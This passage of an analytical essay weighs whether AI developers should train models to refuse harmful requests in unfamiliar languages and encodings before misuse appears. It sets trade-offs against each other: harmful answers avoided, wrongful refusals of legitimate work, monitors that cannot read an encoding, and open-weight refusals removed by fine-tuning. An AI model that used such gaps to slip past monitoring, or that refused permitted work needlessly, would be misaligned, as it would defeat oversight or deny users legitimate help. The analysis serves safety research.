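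A stronger version of the objection is that the same effort could do more good elsewhere. Suppose a gap would normally stay open for 125 days. Training ahead would avoid 6,000 expected harmful answers but cause 730,000 wrongful refusals. Better monitoring that closed the gap after 30 days would avoid almost as many harmful answers (0.3 × 200 × 0.9 × 95 = 5,130) without adding refusals, so it would probably be much less disruptive. Training ahead is more attractive where monitoring works badly, for instance if the monitor can't read the language or encoding.

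### More over-refusal

Safety training has sometimes greatly increased over-refusal, even in languages missing from the training data. Any over-refusal begins as soon as the model is trained, but training against a capability nobody has elicited helps only if the model turns out to have it.

Making a model's responses safer doesn't always mean refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model, handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. This result covers the model's responses, but OpenAI still expected Astra's full set of safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

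Developers can also limit stricter refusals to the users most likely to cause harm. OpenAI trained Astra so that it could apply a more cautious boundary to accounts flagged as high risk. Suppose that, in the 5-day example, flagged accounts send 80% of the harmful requests but only 1% of the harmless ones. Limiting the stricter refusals to those accounts would avoid 192 harmful answers and cause 20 wrongful refusals a day, so the break-even number would fall from 3,042 to 38. This depends on accurate flags, and a system that can't decode an encoding may fail to flag the accounts misusing it.

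### False assurance

A developer that has trained a model on dozens of encodings may grow confident and look less carefully for others. Good test results on the encodings used in training could add to that confidence.

In the 5-day example, a developer that did no early training would expect 0.3 × 200 × 0.9 × 5 = 270 harmful answers before the repair. With early training, it would expect only 6 a day. But if the developer then watched the model less closely and took more than 45 days to close the gap, early training would lead to more harmful answers in total. The total would be higher still if the refusals had failed to transfer and exposure had stayed at 0.9.

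The objection is a reason for developers to keep searching and to test input forms left out of training, but it applies to almost any safeguard. Anthropic expects people to find new ways around its protections. It combines its classifiers with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and with further monitoring after the model has answered.

### Teaching or revealing the skill

To train a model to refuse harmful requests in an encoding, a developer has to show it text in that encoding. If the model can almost read the encoding, this training may teach it to. Suppose the model understands 10% of harmful requests in the encoding and refuses none of them, so its exposure, the share of requests it understands and doesn't refuse, is 0.10. Training raises its understanding to 60% and its refusal rate on the requests it understands to 80%. Exposure is now 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, up from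 0.10. The refusal rate would have to reach about 83% to keep exposure from rising.

It isn't clear how often this happens, but it may explain why Olmo gave more harmful answers in Amharic after safety training. Stronger models need less data to acquire a missing skill, so the risk may be greatest for skills a model is about to gain.

A developer can check for the problem by measuring how well the model understands harmless requests in the encoding before and after training. If understanding rises faster than refusal, the developer can discard that version of the model. The objection mostly doesn't apply to forms the model already reads well, because training can teach it little more about them.

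Training a model to refuse requests for a kind of harm carries less of this risk, because a refusal contains no instructions for causing the harm. Training it on examples of harmful answers would be riskier. Anthropic uses synthetic examples of both harmful requests and harmful answers to train its classifiers, which keeps that material in systems separate from the model people talk to.

The training could also reveal a skill to users. If a model's refusal addresses the content of an encoded request, the user learns that the model can read the encoding. But the user could learn the same thing by sending a harmless question in that encoding. Attackers would learn more from a full list of the forms and subjects in the training data, particularly about what the developer had left out, which is a good argument for keeping the list private.

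### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again whenever elicitation methods improve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that such a developer can then notice and respond if the model's capabilities become dangerous. A developer that releases the weights has to allow for everything outsiders may later do to the model, and no test team can match the whole research community.

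For hosted models, the gap may stay open for days or months, depending mostly on how soon someone finds it. Downloaded copies of open-weight models stay unrepaired, so the year without repair is more realistic for them. A longer example wouldn't change the break-even number of 42, because harmful answers and wrongful refusals would grow at the same rate.

The case for training ahead before releasing weights may be weaker than this suggests, because people who download a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. If three-quarters of the harmful requests went to copies without refusals, training ahead would prevent only 4,380 harmful answers in a year, and the break-even number would rise to 167. People with harmless requests can modify the model too, which would reduce the number of wrongful refusals.

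Early refusal training for open weights mainly protects against people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model. Many of the people a developer should worry about for the most serious harms have both, so refusal training can't replace removing dangerous knowledge before release. A wider safety margin also makes sense, because the developer can't respond if someone later elicits more capability from the model.

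### New input forms and new kinds of harm

Training ahead is easier to justify for new input forms because the developer has already decided which requests to refuse, and a program or translator can produce examples in many languages and encodings.

Wrongful refusals that are barely noticeable across the whole service can still be unfair to one group of users. If all 2,000 a day fell on a language whose speakers send 20,000 harmless requests a day, the model would wrongly refuse one in ten of those requests. Rare encodings are a simpler case, because few people depend on them and most can repeat a harmless request in plain language.

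If developers draw the boundary for a new kind of harm too early, they may put it in the wrong place, and better transfer would then spread the mistake to more requests. Wrongful refusals can also do more harm. If a model won't help a security team find a flaw in the team's own software, the flaw may remain for an attacker to exploit.

A single answer about a new weapon or method of attack could do so much damage that even a small chance of preventing it is worth many refusals. That favours acting early, but a developer can restrict access instead of training the model to refuse. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity skills to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. A developer can loosen such a restriction as it learns more, without retraining the model.

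Anthropic's current policy takes a similar approach to novel chemical and biological weapons. If its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop such a weapon, the company would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to one, which somebody has to identify first. A developer cannot write refusal examples or classifier rules for a harm that nobody has imagined, so it has to rely on general training and on limits to what the model can access and do.
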